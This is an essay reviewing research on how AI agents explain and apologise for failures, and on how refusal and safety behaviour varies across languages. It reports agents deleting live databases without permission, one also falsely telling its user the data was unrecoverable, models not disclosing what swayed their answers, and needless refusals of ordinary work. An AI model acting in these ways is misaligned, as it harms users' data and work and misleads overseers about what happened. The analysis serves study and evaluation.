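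When an agent explains its own error, the cause it gives and the wording it uses can each be inaccurate, and they can differ on who is at fault. An agent that writes "I deleted the folder, as your instruction implied" admits the act but blames the user. An agent can also take all the blame for a failure that was mostly someone else's fault, so an apologetic reply is poor evidence that it has found out what went wrong.

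### Judging a failure as the agent and as a reviewer

A driver who arrives late may blame the traffic, while the people waiting blame laziness. Psychologists call this well-known pattern the actor-observer asymmetry. But when Bertram Malle combined 173 studies of people in 2006, he found almost no asymmetry on average, though it did appear for negative events.

In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in six language models. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 short records of failed tasks in ten fields, including coding, translation and customer service, and told it to leave the cause open to debate. In one record, someone asks an agent to "clean up the code" in a file, and the agent removes functions it takes to be unused. A reader could blame the request for being too vague or the agent for not asking what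 it meant.

Half the records show an agent working for a human user, and the other half show one agent planning the work and another carrying it out. Each model judged every record twice. One prompt presented the work as the model's own, and the other presented it as another agent's work for the model to review. Both times, the model had to choose between a fault in the agent and an outside cause, such as a poor instruction.

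In the table, "asymmetry" means that a model blamed an outside cause when the work was supposedly its own and blamed the agent when it was reviewing. "Reverse" means the opposite. In the remaining records, the model blamed an outside cause both times.

| Model | With a human user: asymmetry | Reverse | Agent blamed both times | Between agents: asymmetry | Reverse | Agent blamed both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
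| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 1% | 94% | 23% | 3% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 1% | 72% | 23% | 10% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 17% | 1% | 79% | 23% | 5% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13% | 2% | 83% | 31% | 8% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29% | 4% | 51% | 29% | 3% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | 18% | 3% | 74% | 25% | 4% | 28% |

When a human user was involved, GPT-5.1 showed the asymmetry in 5% of records, and in 94% it blamed the agent both times. In failures between agents, all six models showed the asymmetry in 23% to 31% of records, and GPT-5.1 did no better than the older GPT-5. As a reviewer, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent that had carried out the work in 65 of these 100 failures, compared with 45 when the prompt identified GPT-5.1 as that agent.

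If verdicts changed at random, they would change in both directions about equally often, so the reverse figures roughly show how much noise there is. In most rows the asymmetry is several times as common as the reverse. The exception is GPT-5.1 with a human user, where the split is five to one and chance alone would produce one at least that uneven about one time in five.

The reviewers' verdicts may have come partly from their assigned role, since a model told that it is a reviewer has a reason to look for faults. The models also hadn't done any of the work, since GPT-5.1 had written all the records. The experiment shows that changing a model's assigned role changes where it puts the fault, but it doesn't show that a model favours itself over others. A stricter test would use failures the model had produced itself, keep its role the same and change only "you" to "another agent".

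The 94% figure is also weak evidence of modesty. Li and colleagues asked for user records in which the agent follows the literal request but misses what the user wanted. A judge who thinks a good assistant should work out the user's intent could reasonably blame the agent every time. Training that rewards models for pleasing users could also produce these verdicts, regardless of who was at fault.

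Because the records have no correct answer, they can't show whether a model finds the true cause. To test that, Li and colleagues used a two-stage system in which the first stage retrieves evidence and the second uses it to answer a question. If the evidence was missing, the second stage could not have succeeded. If all the evidence was there and the answer was still wrong, the second stage was at fault.

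Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to reason about such failures in three steps. The model first writes the reaction its role prompts, such as an agent's complaint about missing information. It then checks this reaction against the evidence and, last, decides on a cause. It learned this format from examples written by GPT-5.1, and further training rewarded it for naming the right cause and giving the right answer.

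After training, the asymmetry on financial questions fell from 22.7% to 5.4%, and the share of correct diagnoses rose from 50.0% to 71.2%. On database questions, the asymmetry fell from 22.2% to 10.2%, and correct diagnoses rose from 35.4% to 61.4%. The model was much more consistent between roles, but it still got the cause wrong in 29% to 39% of cases.

### Self-criticism after a wrong guess

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three people's answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and asked each model to match the answers to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. This was hard because the 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. Lee then told each model who had written each answer and asked what had led to its choices.

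In 603 such sessions, only four explanations blamed the texts or the set-up. The count is low partly because many sessions had no error to explain. Claude Fable 5, for example, got 94% of its matches right when it had no background information. Lee identified blame by searching for particular phrases, and so could have missed explanations that shifted blame in other words.

DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical model. Of its 114 explanations, 68 contained some form of the word "stereotype" and 108 began by thanking the user. Yet without background information, it was the least accurate of the six models, getting 23% of its matches right, below the 33% expected from guessing. It was also the most confident, with an average stated confidence of 88%.

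GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate, at 25%, but only 2 of its 114 explanations mentioned stereotypes. The amount of self-criticism in a model's explanations seems to depend more on the model's usual style than on its error rate.

DeepSeek's diagnosis may still have been correct, since a model that takes formal writing as a sign of age is relying on a stereotype. Lee did not test whether the explanations described what had produced the answers. The models also could not have learned from these explanations, because each session started afresh. The study used only three short texts in one language, so it can show that eloquent self-criticism and poor judgment occur together, but not how often.

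### Reporting what changed an answer

To check whether a model's explanation is true, an experimenter can remove the supposed cause and see whether the answer changes. Zhou, Sang and colleagues did this with users' suggestions in *Did the Model Use That?* (2026). A model answered a question that came with a suggested answer, then answered the same question four times without the suggestion.

Zhou and colleagues counted the suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave that answer at most once in the four repeats. They counted it as non-influential if the model rejected it, or gave the same answer in at least three repeats anyway. They left out the cases in between. The model had to state what it had relied on in the last line of its reply, and should have named the suggestion there only when it was influential.

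Nine of the eleven leading models they tested named influential suggestions in just 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini named 71% of them, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 55% and 23%. Zhou and colleagues combined the two kinds of error in one score:

balanced accuracy = (share of influential suggestions named + share of non-influential suggestions not named) / 2

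GPT-5.5 scored 0.66, the average of 0.55 and 0.77, and none of the eleven models scored higher. A model that always named the suggestion, or never did, would score 0.50.

Some suggestions were correct, so being swayed by one is not always a mistake. But when a wrong suggestion changes a model's answer and the model doesn't mention it, the model leaves out an outside cause of its error. Models also seldom blame the user in Li and colleagues' records. In both cases, they may be deferring to users, or they may not detect what influenced them.

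Training can improve these reports. Zhou and colleagues corrected only the final line of Qwen3-8B's replies to match the results of the removal test, then fine-tuned the model on them. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86. The model may have learned to recognise the kinds of question on which it is easily swayed, so the improvement does not show that it learned to observe its own reasoning, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim that it did.

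A version trained to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning scored 0.74 there but only 0.50 in the final answer, which is the part users see. A model may therefore acknowledge a suggestion in its reasoning without telling the user about it.

### An agent's account of a deleted database

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, described the incident in a widely reported post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

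The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found a token (a digital key that lets one program give commands to another) in an unrelated file and used it to send the deletion command. The volume turned out to hold the live database and its backups. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

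Crane asked the agent why it had done this. Its reply included "I guessed instead of verifying", "I ran a destructive action without being asked", "I decided to do it on my own" and "I violated every principle I was given".

Almost every sentence in the reply has "I" as its subject, usually with an active verb. Even the surrounding circumstances appear as things the agent failed to do, as in "I didn't check if the volume ID was shared across environments". Crane's own account of the incident names several causes that the reply leaves out:

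| Contributing cause | In the agent's reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody had asked for a deletion | "you never asked me to delete anything" |
| The agent did not check what the volume was connected to | "I didn't verify" |
| A token made for managing web domains could also delete storage | Not mentioned |
| Railway's interface deleted the volume without asking for confirmation | Not mentioned |
| Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data | Not mentioned |

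Crane's question may have shaped the reply. "Why did you do it?" identifies the agent as the one who acted and invites an answer that begins with "I". "How did the database come to be deleted?" might have led the agent to mention the token and the backups. A single exchange cannot show whether the wording mattered, but researchers could easily test this by putting both questions to the same agent after the same failure.

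The record also supports some of the reply's claims better than others. The agent did run a destructive command that nobody had requested, but "I violated every principle I was given" is an exaggeration. The longest rule the agent quoted prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. The deletion went through Railway's interface instead, so it violated the rule's purpose more than its wording.

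The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Any reasoning it wrote before the deletion could support this claim about its earlier assumption, but Crane's post reproduces only the command. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that although the statement reads like a confession, such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation so far. An agent could write a plausible confession from just the deleted database and an angry question.

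An earlier incident shows why users should not trust the rest of what an agent writes just because it confesses to an error. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that an agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent called this "a catastrophic failure on my part" and wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking".

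The same agent told the user that he could not restore the data. The software blogger Jack Vanlightly recounts that the user tried anyway and got everything back. The agent had accepted full blame but given a false account of the damage, and a user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data.

PocketOS recovered its data too. Crane first had to rely on a three-month-old backup, but Railway later restored the database. Railway also changed its interface so that customers can undo a deletion for 48 hours, as *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced. That change addresses one of the causes missing from the agent's reply. An engineer who relied only on the reply would have tried to make the agent more careful and left the interface as it was.

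### How wording about an AI affects readers

People also write about AI systems in agentive sentences. Crane's title has an AI agent destroying the data, although most of the post blames Cursor and Railway. On Railway's blog, Abdelwahab writes that the company had already built many safeguards and that the agent "just skipped past them". This description is fair, but it emphasizes the agent's action over the company's decision to leave a route unprotected.

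Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested how such sentences affect readers. The participants, 122 university students, read about a medical chatbot called Dr. A.I. whose advice put several people in hospital. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure", and in the other, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100, and also rated their own experience with AI.

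On average, the wording made almost no difference to the AI's responsibility rating, which was 49.9 after the agentive version and 49.1 after the other. But the effect depended on experience with AI (p = 0.032), and only students with little experience held Dr. A.I. more responsible after the agentive version. Petersen and Almor suggest that people who know little about AI more readily imagine it as a person when a text describes it that way.

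The two versions differ in more than grammar, however. Only the agentive version calls the advice an error. It also says that Dr. A.I. "tried" to give accurate advice based on what it "knew", while the other says that the company designed Dr. A.I. to do so and mentions the company's data. Readers could have responded to these words rather than to the choice of subject. "Experienced" is also a relative term, since half the students rated their experience at 10 or below.

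Petersen and Almor also report that readers of the agentive version held the company less responsible, but the published figures do not clearly support this. The company's average responsibility rating was slightly higher after the agentive version, at 72 compared with 69. The coefficients for wording and for its interaction with experience also have opposite signs, which would normally mean that the effect weakened or reversed as experience increased, yet Petersen and Almor describe it as growing stronger. If the reported effect is real, agentive wording would help companies avoid blame for their products. Some companies have already argued that they are not legally responsible for what their AI systems tell people.

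Readers seem to care far more about what an AI system did than about how a text describes it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American participants read about an AI that hacked bank accounts to make money. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, participants rated the AI's blame at 47 out of 100 and the user's at 87. When the user had asked it only to make money and the AI had chosen to hack, they rated the AI's blame at 74 and the user's at 50.

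The sentence "I decided to do it on my own" conveys the kind of fact that increased blame of the AI in this experiment. A reader of the PocketOS reply might therefore blame the agent more because of that fact, regardless of the sentence's grammar.

Neither experiment used an admission by an AI. If readers react as they did to the human apologies in Wang and McGlone's study, "I deleted your database" could make a chatbot seem both more responsible and easier to forgive. The admission might also draw attention away from the company that runs the chatbot, which has more power to prevent a repeat.

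### Whether a chatbot can apologise

Whether such an admission deserves forgiveness depends partly on whether it is an apology at all. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that a chatbot's apology is not a real one. They use the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of the weightiest kind of apology, including accepting responsibility for the wrong, feeling regret and undertaking not to repeat it. Smith treats this list as an ideal, so falling short of it would make a chatbot's apology weak but not necessarily false. Magnus and colleagues therefore add two arguments.

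Apologising is an act, like passing a verdict, and it requires beliefs about oneself. Magnus and colleagues contend that a chatbot writes "I" because the word is common in its training text, and that repeating first-person language does not give it beliefs about itself. Similarly, someone who hears a friend say "I am angry" does not come to believe that they are angry themselves.

The second argument is that an apology repairs a relationship, so whoever apologises must be able to recognise a wrong, resolve to change and keep that resolution. Many chatbots retain nothing once a conversation ends. They also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. One user told Microsoft Copilot that a wrong answer "the other day" had cost $130. Copilot said it was really sorry before asking what the question had been about.

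One reply is that users can treat the output as a quasi-apology, much as they might treat a chatbot's statements as if a person had asserted them. Magnus and colleagues accept this for statements, because pretending that a chatbot asserts things helps users learn about the world, just as pretending that some stars form a hunter called Orion helps people find their way around the sky. They reject it for apologies, arguing that users who pretend the chatbot is sorry learn only about an imaginary person.

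Magnus and colleagues themselves acknowledge that this objection is weaker if apologies carry information. If a chatbot apologised more strongly for serious errors and declined to apologise when it had been right, a user could learn something from the apology without believing that the chatbot felt regret. On this view, the value of an apology depends on how well it tracks errors, which researchers can measure.

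Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, including Magnus and D'Cruz, take this more practical approach in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), setting aside whether the output is strictly an apology. They showed 162 people a chatbot's mistakes followed by pairs of apologies. Some apologies just said sorry, some expressed sympathy, and others explained how the error happened.

Participants generally preferred apologies that explained the error. They favoured sympathetic apologies when the chatbot had suggested careers based on a woman's gender, and had no clear preference when it had invented a reference. The researchers wrote all the apologies and followed each with a successful correction, so participants had no reason to doubt the explanations. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that, outside the experiment, a chatbot's explanation will often leave out what actually changed its answer. People may therefore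 prefer the kind of apology that most depends on the chatbot explaining itself accurately.

The argument that a model can't apologize sincerely still seems strong where an apology is meant to include a commitment. The agent at PocketOS wrote that it should have asked first, but writing this did not bind it to ask next time. Railway, by contrast, could change its interface and did. If a user is owed a promise that the error won't happen again, it has to come from someone who can keep it.

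### Testing self-blame in more than one language

None of these experiments on models varied the prompt language. Lee's texts and Zhou and colleagues' questions were in English, as were the prompts Li and colleagues published. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model would accept more blame, apologise more or give in to correction sooner in Spanish or Japanese. The evidence from bilinguals recalling their own accidents doesn't answer this either, because it concerns which accidents they remembered.

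A researcher could test whether models assign fault differently for their own errors by adding one factor to the design, which already varies wording, input language and reasoning language separately. Half the prompts would describe the error as the model's own, and half as another agent's. This would double the number of conditions from 8 to 16, so 200 failures would give 3,200 judgments per model.

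The "another agent" condition is essential because a model might be harsher or more lenient towards everyone in a given language. For each language, the researcher would calculate:

asymmetry = blame for another agent's error − blame for the model's own error

Suppose a model rates blame on a seven-point scale. In English it gives 5.0 for another agent's error and 4.2 for its own, and in Spanish it gives 4.6 and 4.4. The model is slightly more self-critical in Spanish, but the larger change is that it is more lenient towards others, which the ratings of its own errors alone would not show. The asymmetry falls from 0.8 in English to 0.2 in Spanish, and that difference of 0.6 is the effect of language on how the model treats itself compared with others.

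The failures should have known causes, as in Li and colleagues' two-stage system, so the researcher can also check whether the model's diagnosis is right. Some should be the agent's fault, some should come from missing information, and some from a user's wrong suggestion. The model should first divide responsibility among the possible causes and then describe the failure in its own words, because it might name the same cause in both languages but admit to it more directly in one.

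Native speakers should classify the replies to compare these descriptions, because counting particular words would not work. A search for "I" and its translations would miss Spanish *borré los archivos* ("I deleted the files"), where only the verb ending identifies the speaker, and Japanese *fairu-o keshite shimaimashita* (file-OBJECT deleted-regrettably), which has no stated subject.

Native speakers would also need to judge how strongly each apology expresses fault. A phrase that sounds like a serious admission in one language may be routine politeness in another, so a model that apologized more often in Japanese would not necessarily be accepting more blame.

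A researcher could measure how readily a model yields to correction by having the user complain about correct answers as well as wrong ones. A model that apologises equally often in both cases is responding to the complaint rather than the error. If it gives up more correct answers in Japanese than in English, the language affects how easily it yields. The researcher should first check that the model finds errors equally well in both languages without a complaint, because a model that understands a case poorly may also be easier to talk out of a correct answer.

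## Safety behaviour across languages and what it implies for alignment

Refusing a request also involves a judgment about conduct, because the model classes the request as something people should not do. Developers test refusals far more often than verdicts of blame, and they have published some results by language. Refusals are therefore the best evidence on whether behaviour learned mostly from English examples carries over to other languages.

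A model can err by helping with a harmful request (wrongful compliance) or by refusing a harmless one (needless refusal). The rate of one error means little without the rate of the other, because a model that refused everything would never comply wrongfully.

### Current results by language

Some leading commercial models now show only small gaps on plain requests in widely spoken languages. Anthropic published both rates by language in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which describes the model's safety testing. The table shows the results for that model and the older Claude Opus 4.6.

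| Language | Opus 4.6: harmful requests handled safely | Opus 4.6: harmless requests refused | Mythos Preview: harmful requests handled safely | Mythos Preview: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.37% | 0.39% | 97.64% | 0.03% |
| Arabic | 99.71% | 1.09% | 97.90% | 0.05% |
| Chinese | 99.36% | 0.57% | 97.53% | 0.08% |
| French | 99.16% | 0.61% | 97.78% | 0.04% |
| Korean | 99.51% | 0.81% | 98.01% | 0.08% |
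| Russian | 99.20% | 0.40% | 97.97% | 0.05% |
| Hindi | 99.59% | 1.11% | 98.06% | 0.06% |

Mythos Preview's results differed by about half a percentage point between languages. Opus 4.6 varied more, and English was its weakest language for harmful requests. It wrongly complied with 1.63% of them in English and 0.29% in Arabic. It also refused fewer harmless requests in English than in any other language. Anthropic ran the harder versions of both tests only in English.

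Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Fable 5.1 pools results from the same seven languages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 handled 94.67% of harmful requests safely. If each language contributed equally, the rate could be about 95% in every language, or 96% in six languages and 87% in the seventh. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its own website, the overall rate rose to 99.53%, a larger change than any difference between languages in the table.

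Other developers' headline figures are no more informative about particular languages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) groups its results on challenging prompts by type of harm. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which covers an older model, reports multilingual safety as a single change from the previous version.

Open models can have much larger gaps. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested models on 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. The table shows how often two versions of Llama 3.1 (2024) gave harmful answers in seven of those languages.

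| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.60% | 3.29% |
| Spanish | 2.90% | 1.00% |
| Polish | 2.25% | 3.29% |
| Czech | 12.95% | 2.79% |
| Lithuanian | 15.40% | 4.93% |
| Slovenian | 33.65% | 7.43% |
| Latvian | 34.55% | 5.64% |

The researchers generated the requests separately in each language, so some sets may be harder than others. But the larger model received the same requests and had no comparable gap, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain why the smaller model failed on a third of the Latvian requests.

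Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report a joint exercise by government AI safety bodies, including those of Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the UK. The bodies tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, and human annotators judged whether each answer was safe and relevant. On average, they found 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's acceptable. Every language came within roughly 10% to 15% of the English result.

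On requests for private information, English was less safe than the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. When only one of the English and Cantonese answers was acceptable, it was about equally likely to be either one. As with AITA verdicts, similar averages can hide many cases in which the language made a difference.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) described the exercise in February 2025, so these results are older than their publication date suggests. Each language also had only one full test run.

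Needless refusals also vary by language. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on 400 medical questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused about 16 of the 3,600 questions (0.44%), 14 of them in Swahili or Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused about two, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

Smaller models did much worse in *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of South Asian languages. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, while Qwen and Llama models refused around 22% to 33% in most languages. Grok 3 and GPT-4o refused harmless prompts least often.

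The language a model writes in can affect whether it refuses a task. *PowerBench* (2026) cites a study in which five models were asked to translate criminal-law rulings into English, French, German and Italian. Two of the models often refused, although translating a court ruling is ordinary legal work, and their refusal rates differed between the four languages.

### Why safety training carries over incompletely

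Most safety examples are in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, says that safety training in other languages is rare and limited to a few languages with plenty of text.

One earlier study, which Krasnodębska and colleagues also cite, tested GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 in the EU's 24 official languages. The models' safeguards tended to fail more often in languages with fewer resources. A shortage of safety examples or of training text in general could explain this, but it is hard to tell which matters more because languages with few safety examples usually have little training text of any kind.

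In their own experiment, Krasnodębska and colleagues changed only the safety examples. They started with versions of the two Llama models that rarely refused harmful requests, then trained them to favour refusals, using preference data that paired each request with a refusal and a harmful answer.

After preference training on 2,889 English examples, the 70B model almost never gave harmful answers in English, but it still did so for 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. The 8B model did better after the same training, at 2.1% in Slovenian and 3.6% in Slovak. This suggests that better comprehension does not always help safety training carry over to other languages, since the larger model should understand them better.

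Weak comprehension does cause some failures. In the joint exercise, one prompt asked in Telugu whether a man living in Yokohama was someone's biological parent. The model replied in incoherent Telugu, then switched to English and wrote about where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. A model that misunderstands a question this badly can't reliably recognise that the question asks for private information.

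A model may also process the meaning of a request without linking it to what it learned about harm in English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared models' internal activity on harmful prompts in different languages. In a low-resource language, literal translations and culturally adapted versions produced similar activity, but both were only weakly connected to the patterns that mark harmful requests in English. The paper describes this evidence as correlational.

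*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) provides stronger evidence for the same idea. It identifies a small set of internal pathways that matter for safety and are common to well-resourced and less-resourced languages. Less-resourced languages that shared more of these pathways were safer to begin with. Interfering with the pathways also affected those languages more, which suggests that the pathways contribute to safety rather than just correlating with it.

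Unreliable grading can hide or exaggerate these failures. Researchers often use a second AI model to grade safety tests, and developers may also use such graders in training. In the joint exercise, the AI grader disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages, including English, they disagreed on 5% or less.

Most often, the grader accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one example, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained the practical requirements and recommended legal advice. The grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human annotator thought its tone and detail encouraged the test.

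A grader that misses harm makes a language look safer than it is, but a grader can also make a language look less safe than it is. In *AfriGuard* (2026), a baseline grader recorded few refusals of unsafe prompts in most of ten African languages and more in English translation. The researchers' own grader recorded higher refusal rates in the African languages, which they suggest is because it could process longer texts without cutting them off. Part of the apparent safety gap therefore probably came from the baseline grader.

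Many products also use separate filters to block harmful requests or answers, and these may fail in some languages even when the model does not. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes models built to classify content under a written policy. OpenAI tested these models' general knowledge in 14 languages, but notes that this does not directly assess how well they classify content. The Frontier Model Forum says it is unclear whether safety declines outside English because of the model, the filters or both, and recommends testing them separately.

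### What a gap implies about the model

Llama 3.1 8B's rate was 0.60% in English but above 34% in Latvian, which shows that an English test can establish little about other languages. The newest commercial models may not have gaps this large, but a pooled score or an English-only test cannot rule them out.

Differences in safety behaviour between languages also offer evidence about what a model has learned. Translating a harmful request doesn't make it less harmful, so a model that has learned to avoid the harm should do so in every language it understands well. If it understands the translated request but responds without the caution it shows in English, training may have taught it to respond to particular English phrases instead.

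Comparing both kinds of error can help to distinguish poor comprehension from a difference in severity. A model that cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones will make more of both errors. A model that is merely stricter will comply wrongfully less often and refuse needlessly more often. Psychologists use a standard formula to separate these effects:

separation = *z*(share of harmful requests handled safely) − *z*(share of harmless requests refused)

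Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. For Opus 4.6, the separation is 2.14 − (−2.66), or 4.80, in English and 2.64 − (−2.29), or 4.93, in Hindi. By this rough measure, the model distinguished harmful from harmless requests about equally well in both languages but was stricter in Hindi. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones would score only 2.56, and changing its strictness would not raise that score.

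The calculation treats every safe answer as a refusal, although Anthropic also counts safe redirection as a safe answer. The grader may also have missed harmful content in Hindi, which would inflate the safety rate. But that would not explain why the model refused more harmless requests in Hindi, so it is probably stricter in that language.

Developers can correct such a difference by adjusting how readily the model refuses in each language, much as they could correct the shift in severity that Li, Kang and De Bie found. It would be more worrying if a model prioritised the victim's safety in one language and the family's reputation in another. The model would then have learned different values in each language, and making it stricter or more lenient overall would not remove that difference.

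Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* looks directly for differences in values. The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations with three Claude models in 20 languages and used Claude to label the values in each answer. They then placed the answers on four scales, one of which runs from warmth to rigour, after controlling for the task, the topic and the values users expressed.

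Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian, so two people who ask about the same business plan in Hindi and Russian might get different impressions of how good it is. Claude was most cautious in English, most deferential in Arabic, and most candid in Dutch, including about its own errors.

These findings do not establish that Claude has different priorities in each language. A warm answer and a blunt one can reach the same verdict, and Claude may have labelled ordinary politeness in some languages as warmth. The four scales also account for only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed. Anthropic suggests that uneven training data may cause the differences, because training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data. Anthropic does not yet know which properties of the data are responsible.

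Even a difference in severity matters if users cannot see it. Most models in Li, Kang and De Bie's study judged the narrator more leniently in Chinese. Suppose two neighbours quarrel over a broken fence and ask the same model who was at fault, one in English and the other in Chinese. The model might therefore tell the English speaker to apologise and the Chinese speaker that no apology is needed. Each neighbour would see only one answer and could easily take it for an impartial opinion.

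### The case for local variation

Some answers should differ from place to place. The joint exercise included requests that would infringe copyright, including one involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese annotators judged the answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the poem has been out of copyright since 2016. The request was therefore harmless there, and refusing it would have been an error.

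Vij and colleagues found that models avoided blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where people might find bluntness rude. Whether an answer is dangerous can also depend on local conditions. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a country with few controls on biological materials, where an answer that would be low-risk elsewhere could really help an attacker.

A broader objection to making models consistent is that people disagree about families, authority and fault, partly along cultural lines. With current training data, a model that gave the same verdict everywhere would often take its norms from English texts. Speakers of other languages could reasonably object to having an outsider's judgment presented as neutral.

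This is a good argument for adapting to a user's circumstances, but prompt language is a poor guide to them. An English speaker in Toronto can freely copy *The Waste Land*, while one in London cannot, because British copyright lasts 70 years after the author's death. A Spanish speaker may live in Madrid, Lima or Texas. When the law or local custom matters, a model can ask where the user lives or state which place its answer applies to.

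The argument also requires the model to adapt correctly. Farid and colleagues found that models' verdicts often didn't match those of people who spoke the prompt language, so a difference between languages is not in itself evidence of cultural sensitivity. Disagreement among people doesn't justify such a difference either, because two human advisers may hold different views, whereas when one model changes its verdict with the language, there may be no reason for the change that could be defended to either user.

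Anthropic has not settled how much variation across languages it wants. It says some differences may reflect conversational norms, while others may mean that Claude serves some language communities less well. It proposes considering what speakers of those languages want.

### Showing users both answers

One way to decide whether a difference is acceptable is to ask whether the user would endorse it after seeing both answers. Researchers could show people the two answers, translated into a language they read well, and ask whether the reason for the difference is good. Asking which answer they prefer would be a less strict test, since someone may prefer an answer just because it favours them.

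Suppose a parent asks in Swahili how much of a common medicine is safe for a child, and the model refuses to answer. When asked in English, it gives the standard dose and advises checking the label. Hardly any parents who saw both answers would endorse this difference, because the child's need is the same. When refusing is correct, however, users might well accept an indirect refusal in Japanese and a blunt one in English, as long as both made clear what the model would not do.

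The test fails if we ask only someone who wants to cause harm. A man who wants to track his former partner's movements would accept getting help in one language and a refusal in the other. For harmful requests, the people the answer could hurt must also accept the difference, and his former partner would have no reason to accept less protection because he wrote in Latvian.

In the dispute over the paternity test, a model sided against the wealthy parents when prompted in English and with them when prompted in Chinese. The parents would probably prefer the Chinese answer and their son's pregnant girlfriend the English one, so asking them which they prefer would not settle the dispute.

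It is more useful to ask why the verdicts differ. If the family's community expects parents to support a grandchild only after such a test, and the model mentions this, even the girlfriend might accept that the custom is relevant, though she could still reject it. If only the prompt language differs, neither side has been given a reason. The model should then give the same verdict in both languages, or say in both that the case is close and explain which values support each side.

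Suppose a coding agent deletes the wrong folder. In English it reports "I deleted the folder without checking its contents", and in Spanish *Se borró la carpeta porque la instrucción era ambigua* ("The folder got deleted because the instruction was ambiguous"). A Spanish speaker might find *se borró* natural, but in the Spanish report the agent also blames the instruction and doesn't mention that it failed to check the folder's contents.

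Few users would endorse that change after seeing the English report, because they need the facts to prevent another deletion. The agent should report the same action, causes and chances of recovery in every language. Its apology can vary, as long as users in each language understand how serious the error was.

A study based on this test should include a control in which some participants compare two answers the model gave to the same prompt in the same language. If they objected to those differences as often as others objected to differences between languages, the problem would be the model's general inconsistency, and fixing its behaviour in one language would not solve it. Researchers should also hide which answer came from which language, so that participants don't favour their own.

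The test cannot settle disagreements about whether a reason is good, but it can identify differences that almost nobody would defend, and developers could start with those.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to train models on safety examples in more languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues compared training on English alone with training on a balanced set covering all 12 languages they studied. The table shows the average rate of harmful answers after each kind of training, for the six languages with the most resources and for the other six.

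| Model and languages | English only | All 12 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, well-resourced languages | 1.17% | 0.17% |
| Llama 70B, less-resourced languages | 9.06% | 0.77% |
| Llama 8B, well-resourced languages | 1.76% | 1.06% |
| Llama 8B, less-resourced languages | 3.29% | 5.98% |

Balanced training greatly helped the larger model but made the smaller one worse in the languages the extra examples were meant to help. The researchers nevertheless describe it as the best option overall for both models. The smaller model's lowest overall average, 2.13%, came from training on every language except English.

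The balanced set also had 34,668 examples, 12 times as many as the English set, so the larger model's improvement might come partly from more examples rather than more languages. A comparison with 34,668 English examples, or with 2,889 examples spread over the 12 languages, would separate the two effects.

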